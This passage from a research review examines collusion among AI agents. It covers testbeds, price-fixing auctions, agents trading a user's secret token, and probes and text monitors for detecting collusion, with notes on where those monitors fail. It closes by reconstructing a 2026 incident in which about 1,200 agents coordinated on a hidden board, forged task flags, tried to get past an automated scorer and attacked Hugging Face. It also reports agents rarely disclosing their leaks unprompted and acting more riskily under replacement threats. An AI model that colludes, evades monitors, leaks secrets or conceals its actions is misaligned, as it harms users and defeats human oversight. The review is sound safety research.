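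Whether the agents collude therefore seems to differ by model. Pairs that negotiate are colluding in the ordinary sense, while Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-6-Luna look much more like agents that learn the same lesson separately. The 93.6% figure combines both, so it is best read as the share of games in which mutual review broke down at least once, and only as an upper limit on collusion. Pairing Gemini 3.7 Flash with a partner that always refuses would help show whether it colludes, but Luo and colleagues tried this only with Qwen.

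For an overseer, the immediate damage is the same under either reading. In the games where the log could not get through, untrained Qwen reviewers accepted 21 of the 26 faulty pieces of work they saw. Which reading is right may matter when the overseer tries to stop the mutual approval. After Cahyono deleted the record of past conversations from both agents' memories and switched off the reward, mutual approval fell to 22% of episodes in Gemini pairs that had drifted into it without an agreement. It continued in 96% of episodes in the five pairs that had openly agreed to it, apparently because the agents had also written the agreement into the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

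## Tests of collusion in groups of agents with shared or rival goals

In a larger group, some agents can work together at the expense of the rest, which is impossible when there are only two agents uncritically approving each other's work. If experimenters know how well the whole group could have done, they can measure how much the sub-group gains and how much the others lose.

### A task with a known best score

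Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built *Colosseum*, a testbed based on this idea. They released it in February and later extended the main comparison from six models to 19. In the testbed's simplest task, six agents divide up work tickets like those software teams use. They discuss on a public board who should take what, and then each claims one ticket or sits out. The group earns points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points when more than one agent claims the same ticket, and also for the work itself, by an amount that depends on the skills and free hours of the agent doing it. Because the tickets can be divided in a limited number of ways, there is a best possible joint score to compare the group's result with.

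The researchers run the task once with the public board alone. They then run it again from the same starting conditions, but give two agents, chosen at random, a private channel as well. The shortfall from the best joint score is called regret. A sub-group of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if

F(x*) − F(s, r) ≥ Δ,

where F is the joint score that the designer wants the agents to maximise, x* is the best set of choices for the whole group, s is what the sub-group chooses, and r is what the other agents choose when nobody colludes. Δ is a positive threshold.

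Suppose the best joint score is 100. The agents score 94 with only the public channel, a regret of 6, and 82 with the private channel, a regret of 18. With the private channel, they count as colluding at any threshold up to 18. But at a threshold of 5, they would also count as colluding with only the public channel, even though they were honest and just fell short of the best score. Nakamura and colleagues accept that agents may never reach the optimum, so in practice they use the score from normal operation as the reference. Here that reference is 94, and the score with the private channel is 12 points lower.

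The definition does not require intent or messages, so two agents that ruin the schedule through incompetence can also meet it. Comparing matched runs with and without the private channel helps, because a merely incompetent pair should do about as badly in both.

A pair might also raise its own score without lowering the total. To detect this, Nakamura and colleagues calculate how many more points each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. They average this figure separately for the pair and for the other agents. The pair's coalition advantage is the others' average minus the pair's. If each member of the pair could have earned 1 more point and each of the other four agents could have earned 4 more, the advantage is 3.

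The two measures can give different results, as they did in a harder task where agents run hospital departments, schedule patients and share supplies. The researchers told some coalitions to profit while leaving the joint score roughly unchanged. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of the central stockpile came out ahead while regret stayed at the honest level, so an auditor who looked only at regret would have missed the collusion. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they could do little except rearrange appointments. How much damage colluding agents do therefore depends on their jobs as well as on the model.

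### Talking of collusion and acting on it

Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' messages and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5. They compared three conditions. In the control, the agents had only the public board. In the unprompted condition, two of them also had the private channel, but their instructions were the same as in the control and nothing hinted at collusion. In the prompted condition, the researchers told those two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward.

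When the agents received no prompting, the private channel raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 across the 19 models (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval (−0.52 to 1.19) is compatible with no effect. The paper's headline finding, that most models showed a propensity to collude once they had a secret channel, therefore rests mainly on talk that the judge considered more collusive, not on reliable gains for the agents.

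Half a point is also a modest rise. On the simplest of the judge's three scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and a 3 means clear coordination consistent with collusion. Two agents with a private channel will naturally use it to discuss who takes which ticket, and the judge may rate the same conversation higher because it is private. To check the judge, three people rated 36 of the transcripts. The judge's rankings were similar to theirs on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less so on whether agents had tried to influence others (0.37) or deceive them (0.42).

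Some agents stated their plans explicitly. In one unprompted run, an agent running on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, privately told its partner that it would publicly claim a ticket so that a third agent would switch to another. Yet pairs of Kimi K2 agents gained little from such plans, a pattern that Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". To test whether this was because other agents had already taken the best tickets, the researchers let the pair choose first. The pair still did not gain significantly, because the agents did not make the better choices available to them.

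GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite pattern in the original comparison. The judge found little collusion in its messages, but the pair's advantage was 18.5% above the control. Nakamura and colleagues call this "hidden collusion". Across the 19 models, those whose talk became more collusive did not gain more (correlation −0.24, interval −0.63 to 0.24). The interval is too wide to show that talk and action are unrelated, but the result gives auditors no reason to use one as a proxy for the other.

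A plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward worked better for Kimi K2 than instructions that added deception and manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low advantage with or without the instruction. Prompted pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents had an average advantage of 3.8 over 40 runs, which fell to 0.4 when a monitor read the private channel and posted any coalition planning on the public board. Collusion can therefore benefit agents in this task, at least for that model, so a lack of possible gain does not fully explain the weak unprompted result.

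### An advantage that nobody sought

Nakamura and colleagues ran 50 matched pairs of runs with GPT-4.1-mini to see whether its unprompted advantage would hold up. The private channel raised the advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30 that narrowly excludes zero. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its high score in the first ten runs. That caution is justified, because if they had tested all 19 models with 50 pairs each and the channel had no effect on any of them, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one result this strong. Individual runs also vary a great deal. In one set of five control runs with GPT-4o-mini, the coalition's regret ranged from 0 to about 20.

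If the result is real, the channel must have caused the gain, because the researchers picked the pair at random and changed only the channel. But the pair may have gained without colluding. Two colleagues who share an office, for example, will divide work between themselves more smoothly than people who see each other only at the weekly meeting, and they may end up with the better jobs without meaning anyone harm.

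In a hypothetical case, every agent at first misses out on 4 points through a poor choice. With a private channel, two of them avoid a clash and each earns 3 points more, while nobody else earns less. Their regret falls from 4 to 1 and their advantage rises from 0 to 3, but the joint score rises by 6, so the overseer is better off. The pair could get the same advantage by steering the others into bad choices, but that would lower the joint score.

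An unintended rise in advantage therefore shows that a private channel can favour the agents that have it. It is evidence of collusion only if the group's score also falls or its rules are broken, so calling it "hidden collusion" before checking for either is misleading.

### An offer that agents can refuse

In Colosseum, agents are given the private channel without choosing it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, May 2026) uses two four-player games to test whether agents would take such an advantage if they were free to decline it.

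In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players gather apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. They can also freeze one another for a few turns.

One player receives an offer of a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or private hints on how to play. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A player that accepts must name a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. Refusing carries no penalty.

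Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Accepting often didn't lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints but named Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of its acceptances produced an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in five other ways. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the private channel:

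| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: secret and unfair | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral: private and exclusive, with no unfair or adversarial language | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention that the game's designer is offering it | 0% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| No statement that the advantage is unfair | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
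| Ethical concerns raised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% |

A tester would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepts a means of colluding if they used only the standard wording, and that it always does if they used only the neutral wording. The standard wording tests whether an agent will take an advantage it knows to be unfair. The neutral wording also tests whether the agent works out for itself that the advantage is unfair, so accepting that offer does not prove that the agent is dishonest.

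Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout. They point out that an attacker has no reason to label a tool unfair. The neutral wording is therefore the more realistic test for a developer worried about attackers, but it gives weaker evidence that a model is willing to cheat.

Each of the larger models received the standard offer 100 times for each tool, and nearly all gave the same answer every time, so the repetitions can't be treated as 100 independent observations. Because the answers changed with the wording, testing six wordings reveals more than repeating a single one hundreds of times.

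Refusals also need a comparison, so the researchers offered tools that every player could have on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these, which suggests that it had objected to the unfairness of the secret tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them too, so unfairness alone cannot explain why it refused the secret tools. Under the neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless tools in at most 37% of cases, compared with 49% to 100% for the secret ones, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

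The goal also mattered for some models. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints in only 14% of cases, though it still always took the private channel. The eight open-weight models did not change their answers. Zeng and Rudzicz report that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refuse the unfair offer and accept the neutral one.

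To see how agents use the tools, the researchers had four small open-weight models continue playing. In Liar's Bar, players with a private channel challenged in 30.7% of cases, down from 97.6% without one, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32. About three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The hints had a similar effect, but that result is less informative because the hints for this game told the partners to spare each other, whereas players with the private channel made the pact themselves.

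### Sellers that could message each other

Researchers had already let rival agents communicate in simulated markets. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, set up a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and an agent could trade one lot per round. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. The sellers' instructions did not suggest using these messages to fix prices.

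The sellers that could message each other coordinated more, according to a model that read their reasoning, and they asked for higher and more similar prices. It is less clear whether they sold at higher prices. The average trade was at $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the confidence intervals overlap. Total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, again with overlapping intervals. If those average prices are typical, the sellers made roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, because they had agreed on prices that many buyers wouldn't pay.

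Pressure from management had a clearer effect. In sessions where the sellers' chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that didn't keep healthy profit margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Without the threat, an overseer that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them brought the price down to $86.24. With both the threat and the overseer, the price was $96.16, so the overseer made almost no difference. But high prices alone do not show that the sellers were colluding, because a seller under this threat has reason to hold out for a high price whether or not the others do. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

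*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an online post about models from mid-2025, covers more models but has a weaker measure. Three buyers and three sellers, each aiming to maximise its own profit, traded for eight rounds with an optional chat. OpenAI's o3 then rated each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games rated 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

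Many of the quoted messages propose minimum prices or taking turns to win, which would be price-fixing in a real market. Others show a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets, although this one was supposed to use sealed bids. The ratings are one model's judgments of what the agents said, so they don't establish how much the other traders lost. The agents were also told in their instructions that they were only execution algorithms and that a separate system handled risk checks, which may lead an agent to leave questions of legality to someone else.

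### Help in exchange for a secret

In trials that the company AE Studio ran in autumn 2026, a group of agents offered help to an agent that was stuck, whereas the agents in the auctions had needed each other's agreement to keep prices up. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports that nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. They could get the solution from a forum with 24 other agents, but only if they handed over the token and ran an unfamiliar setup script.

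Across 181 of these swarm trials, agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. The large difference suggests that the swarm mattered, but TechRadar does not explain what was asked of visitors to the ordinary forums. If less was demanded of them, some of the difference comes from the demands rather than the other agents.

The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that a different agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others. The chief executive's threat in the auctions had a similar effect, though this threat was about finishing the job.

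Few agents reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave up the token, eight told their users unprompted, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. For the script, agents volunteered this in 15 of 117 cases and admitted it when asked in 109. The totals of 43 and 117 are larger than 15% and 24% of the 181 trials, which would be about 27 and 43. Either some trials had several offenders or the counts include other trials. These results suggest that overseers learn far more by asking agents directly than by waiting for them to report.

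Models differed here too. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaking. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, is concerned that many start-ups choose such models because they are cheaper. Price itself is unlikely to explain the difference, since the models also come from different developers with different safety training.

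An agent that trades its user's secret for a solution is colluding in this report's sense, because it gains at the user's expense. However, the trade is a one-off exchange with strangers, who proposed it. The trials measure whether an agent resists such a proposal. They don't test whether it would propose one itself.

### Who supplied the channel, the motive and the partner

Agents that collude need a way to communicate, a reason to do so and someone to do it with. In these tests, the researchers supplied most of this:

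| Test | Channel | Motive | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, unprompted | Researchers | None beyond the shared task | Researchers, at random |
| Colosseum, prompted | Researchers | Researchers, by telling the pair to serve a coalition | Researchers, who formed the coalition |
| Voluntary Collusion | Researchers, as an offer that the agent could refuse | The game, usually with an instruction to maximise points | The agent, from three candidates who could refuse |
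| Auctions | Researchers | Researchers, by telling agents to maximise profit | Researchers, who put the rival traders on the channel |
| AE Studio trials | Researchers, through the forum | A stalled task, sometimes with a threat of replacement | Researchers, who put 24 agents on the forum |

The unprompted version of Colosseum gives agents the least motive to collude and has the weakest evidence of collusive action. This is only a hint that motive matters more than opportunity, because the tests also differ in their models, tasks and measures. A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and add the channel, the motive and the partner one at a time. Colosseum comes closest to this because it adds the channel before the instruction.

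None of the tests measures how often agents would look for a partner or create their own channel. This is a serious gap because the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did both.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave a group of agents mathematical problems to solve, along with a public board, private messages and a shared library of successful solutions. The researchers intended the group and its channels for honest work, and nobody told the agents to cheat. Cheating began when one agent found a flaw in the system that checked the answers. Some agents later challenged the cheating, also without outside prompting.

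Drexler counted on this kind of defection as a safeguard, but most of the other tests allow little opportunity for it. In Colosseum the remaining four agents cannot see the private channel, so they have nothing to report. In Voluntary Collusion a player can turn down an invitation, but the rules don't allow it to warn the others.

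## Tests of methods for detecting collusion

Experimenters usually know which agents are colluding because they set up the collusion themselves. An overseer has to infer this from evidence. The agents' messages may contain an agreement, or their behaviour may form a pattern that no single action reveals, such as rival suppliers taking turns to win contracts. An overseer that runs the models can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

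### From scores to alarms

A detector typically gives each case a score, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. Researchers often summarise its performance by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two collusive cases score 9 and 4, and three innocent ones score 6, 3 and 1, the collusive case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

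The overseer must also choose a threshold for raising alarms. In this example, a threshold of 5 catches one of the two collusive cases and wrongly flags one of the three innocent ones. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an overseer needs, especially if collusion is rare.

Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is collusive, and a detector flags 90% of collusive exchanges and 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 exchanges, it would flag 90 of the 100 collusive ones and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

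Catching every collusive exchange would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Even the original detector could be useful if someone can check each alarm with little effort, because it narrows 100,000 exchanges to about 1,100 that need checking, but it would be a poor basis for shutting agents down automatically.

### Evidence from outside the models

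Many overseers cannot see the activations of the models they monitor. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers platforms where agents from different companies interact, such as a procurement site where suppliers' agents submit bids. The suppliers might agree on who wins each round while every bid looks defensible. The site's operator can see only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, and perhaps not all of those.

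Ghanem proposes combining several statistical tests. One checks over many runs whether an agent's output helps predict an outcome it should have no bearing on. Another shuffles the agents' identities in the records to see whether a pattern depends on which agent did what.

If each round were decided by a fair coin toss, the chance that two suppliers would win alternately for ten rounds would be 1 in 512. Such a pattern is stronger evidence against chance than for collusion. Two honest suppliers could also alternate, because one that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next. A detector that looks for such patterns therefore needs records of honest agents in similar circumstances for comparison.

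Ghanem's paper sets out the detector and the experiments to test it, but the figures in its results tables are illustrative placeholders, so it provides no evidence yet of how well the detector works. The detector's nearest predecessor is the method in Om Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), which also looks for statistical dependence in agents' outputs. According to Ghanem, that method adapts only to a fixed family of hiding techniques, and Tailor tested it on agents without tools.

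Colosseum's regret measure is another kind of behavioural evidence, though it can miss collusion that does not harm the group's result. Detectors that see only what agents send also face the mathematical limit on telling hidden messages from ordinary text. That limit does not cover activations, because they provide evidence beyond what agents send.

### Probes and NARCBench

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. Researchers record activations from agents they know to be colluding and from honest ones, and then fit a weight for each number. The probe scores a new agent by a weighted sum,

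s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d,

where the z's are the agent's activations at one point in the model and the w's are the fitted weights. In the Qwen3-32B model, d is 5,120. With so many weights and only a few hundred examples, a probe can separate almost any two groups it has trained on, so only its results on new cases are informative.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. Its 50 core scenarios cover 17 fields, from medicine to sport. In each, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. One committee, for example, decides which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusive version, two members have secret instructions to favour the patient with the weaker medical case, because a hospital benefactor wants that patient chosen. These two plan in private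 before three rounds of public discussion, and then all four members give a recommendation. In the control version, all four are honest.

Some agents ignored the instruction. The researchers kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed coordination.

They then applied the trained probes to two kinds of unfamiliar case. The first is a set of six new tasks, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The second is a game of blackjack in which one player tracks the cards and uses a code hidden in casual conversation to tell a partner when to bet more.

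An overseer also has to turn four agents' scores into one verdict without knowing which of them are colluding. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and eight can form 247. Rose and colleagues tried five methods. The simplest takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.5. The table shows the range of AUROC across the five methods:

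| Model | Committees | Six new tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

GPT-OSS-20B's results on the new tasks cover only three of the six, because the researchers obtained no usable collusion from it in the others.

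On the committees, at least one method is perfect for every model. On the new tasks, the best method scores between 0.72 and 0.93, but it differs from model to model. The best method for GPT-OSS-20B, for example, is the worst for Qwen3-32B. An overseer facing an unfamiliar task would therefore not know in advance which method to use. Rose and colleagues expected something like this, since no test is known to be best for finding a hidden group of unknown size.

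Results at a practical threshold are weaker. On the new tasks, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one run in 1,000 were collusive, about 4% of the runs it flagged would actually be collusive. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because there were only 36 innocent runs. A detector that wrongly flags 8% of innocent runs would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 36.

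Language models that read only the conversation did badly on the blackjack games when given no guidance, which looks like the strongest argument for probes. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusive games, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the 20 innocent ones. When the researchers described the threat to Claude and showed it examples of card counting, it classified all 40 games correctly, so the conversations contained enough evidence for a reader that knew what to look for. Rose and colleagues consider it fairer to give the reader the same committee examples that the probes were trained on. With those, Claude caught 11 of the 20 collusive games and raised no false alarms.

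### Scores that include the result

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) argues that three pitfalls in testing account for most of the probes' apparent success. The study reused the 50 committee scenarios with agents running on Qwen3-14B. Each committee had three to eight members, and at least one but not all of them were colluders, secretly briefed to push a target option. A collusion attempt counted as successful if every colluder voted for the target, which happened in 412 of 1,000 attempts.

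They also staged 1,900 innocent discussions. Some were ordinary, but others resembled collusion. In some of these, agents coordinated privately for an honest reason, and in others they received the collusion brief but refused it.

The first pitfall is scoring a discussion after the vote, because successful collusion by definition includes votes for the target and honest discussions rarely do. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without examining the discussion, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language models that read the conversation also did much worse before the vote, with their AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.67.

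It is less clear how much this affects NARCBench. Mohsin and Rahman say that it scores its committees after the vote. In the revised paper, Rose and colleagues say that they averaged activations from the three rounds of discussion before the vote, but other passages describe measuring them at the final recommendation. For the new tasks, they took activations at the end of each agent's final answer, so the outcome could have helped the probes on those tasks.

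NARCBench also leaves out committee attempts that failed to win both colluders' votes. Mohsin and Rahman recommend counting every attempt and scoring it before the outcome. Their later results do both:

| Detector | Attempts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | 7% | 0.76 |
| Classifier that counts words in agents' messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the public discussion | 25% | 0.67 |
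| Probe trained with the look-alike cases | 86% | 0.99 |

The NARCBench probe has a higher AUROC than either text reader, but it catches far fewer collusion attempts at the strict threshold because many of its highest scores go to agents that refused the brief and other cases that only resemble collusion.

### Agents that refused the instruction

The second pitfall is that a probe may detect an instruction to collude rather than the agent's decision to do so. In NARCBench, every colluder had such an instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction alone.

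Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this. They varied the wording and gave some honest agents a forceful manner. They also kept the instruction out of the prompts for the public discussion, but it remained in each colluder's system prompt, which the model still processes when it writes a public message. Finally, they trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not. This suggests that random differences in the data were not a problem, but it doesn't test whether a probe would detect the instruction, because neither half had been given one.

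Agents that refuse to collude provide a better test. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the same brief and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that the agents had decided not to take part. A probe trained by NARCBench's method scored an AUROC of 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from these refusers, about the same as guessing.

The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of agents that refused to collude and 19% of ordinary honest agents. The detector mostly picked up whether an agent had been given the opportunity to collude, so it wrongly flagged most of those that refused.

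A new probe, trained with refusers and other look-alikes among the innocent examples, separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But it could have done this by detecting the brief and the presence or absence of the extra sentence about refusing.

To find out, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. The brief therefore seems to supply most but not all of the signal. Some of the fall may have occurred because the probe had never trained on messages without their original context.

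Two further results avoid that difficulty. The probe flagged 59% of cases in which agents received the brief but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% when the colluders acted and 5% when agents refused. A version of the probe that ran during the discussion usually raised the alarm in the same round that the brief arrived, before the agents had done much about it.

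A probe that detects instructions is still useful, for example, if an attacker slips an instruction into part of an agent's input that the overseer can't see. An overseer that can read the prompts needs the probe less, since it can look for the instruction directly.

### What public messages leave out

Researchers often show the value of probes by comparing them with monitors that read text. The third pitfall is to assume that a large gap in performance means the text monitors are bad at reading.

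In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how much any reader could learn from the messages, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each one supported. They then trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught only 5% of attempts. It caught none of the attempts in which the colluders had kept quiet about the target, while the probe caught 77% of them.

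Two of Mohsin and Rahman's text monitors did better than the classifier, at 20% and 25%, so its result can't be the upper bound for text monitors that they treat it as. Messages evidently contain clues besides the option they support, such as tone. The classifier's result shows how little the agents' stated positions reveal, and the best possible text monitor could do better by an unknown amount.

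Most of the quiet attempts failed. They made up 19% of the successful attempts and, by implication, about 84% of the unsuccessful ones. A text monitor would therefore miss a smaller share of the attempts that changed a vote than the 57% suggests. An overseer would still want to know about the failed attempts, because the same agents might succeed next time.

### Signs of a decision

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision to collude itself by giving agents the collusion brief and telling them they could choose whether to join. Since joiners and refusers had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate them could not rely on the instruction. The probe separated them in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and refusers without the brief, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

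The activations therefore contain some information about what an agent has decided, but the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one discussion in 1,000 were collusive, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed on something honest. Adding more examples of agents that joined in did not improve the probe.

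Another experiment replaced the agents' brief with fine-tuning on replies from earlier colluders, so that any collusive goal was in the model's weights. In a pilot, agents fine-tuned this way voted for the target 96% of the time, while agents fine-tuned on honest replies never did. The probe trained with look-alikes separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and did almost as well on messages written before any agent had publicly supported the target.

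This is the best evidence that a probe can detect more than an instruction. However, the fine-tuned agents had learned from colluders' replies, and the probe may have responded to traces of their style. The test also covered only ten scenarios. At the threshold set on the earlier cases, the probe flagged every collusive discussion, but it also flagged 21% of discussions involving the honestly trained agents.

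In Mohsin and Rahman's interpretation, these probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, wherever it came from. On that view, the probes' perfect scores on NARCBench are good evidence that probes can find agents instructed to collude, but much weaker evidence that they can find agents that decide to collude on their own.

### Collusion without instructions

Both groups tried their probes on the game in which two agents drift into approving each other's work without the required log. Rose and colleagues ran 48 new games of ten rounds each, and at least one agent broke the rule in 229 of the 480 rounds. Their best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three were at chance. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on games that Shi's team had released, while a word-counting classifier scored 0.89 on the same games.

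The two groups seem to disagree about whether text reveals the behaviour, though they studied different games. Mohsin and Rahman say that the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for collusive reasoning in the 229 rounds, and it found only two cases, but it read the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections, not the messages between them. In Shi's original experiment, some models negotiated openly while others reached the same behaviour in silence. A text monitor might work well on models that negotiate openly and fail on the silent ones.

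Rose and colleagues also simulated part of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents could share a solution on a message board. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted one. The methods' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but with four positive cases these figures are very weak evidence of how well the methods work.

Detectors that use text, behaviour or activations share the weakness that researchers train and test them mainly on staged collusion, where the collusive cases are known. Real logs are unlabelled and hard for people to read. The right threshold also varies between settings. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. An overseer can reset the threshold using honest activity from the new setting, but must first be confident that the activity is honest.

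The mutual-approval game partly solves the labelling problem, because a program can check whether an agent accepted work that lacked the log. But the label shows only that an agent broke a rule, and Rose and colleagues counted rounds in which only one agent did so. A detector trained on those labels could score well without detecting any cooperation between the agents.

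## Unplanned coordination among OpenAI agents in 2026

In almost all of these tests, researchers decided which agents could communicate and gave them something to gain by colluding. Twice in 2026, large numbers of agents found one another without anyone planning it. The better documented case ended in the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed it from the agents' messages and private reasoning. In the other, agents left messages for each other on a public German wiki, where outside researchers found them.

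### Impossible tasks and a request for help

In early July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Under its instructions, using any other route counted as failure. But for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets, the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. The test's developers included these targets unintentionally, since it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. Many agents therefore had a task they could not complete, and some had several days to spend on it.

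About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all used the same internal service. Agents that explored it for a way to cheat found traces of the others. One of them concluded that its task was impossible, realised that other agents might be working on similar tasks, and left a short message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main board. By the end of 13 July, five days after the first message, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

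"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so the agents on the board were at most about 6% of those running. Many of the rest probably never came across the board, and others had tasks they could solve, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused to join.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read the transcript of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Most of what the group did over the next few days, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check, which Wijk and colleagues understand OpenAI had not set up.

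### How the work was divided

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it detailed notes. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate, "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

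The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate looked at how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The responsible agent later returned and thanked the teammate. Other agents followed the rules only in form. One gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then treated the silence as consent. In another case, an agent had asked everyone to leave its shared work alone but found that it had changed anyway.

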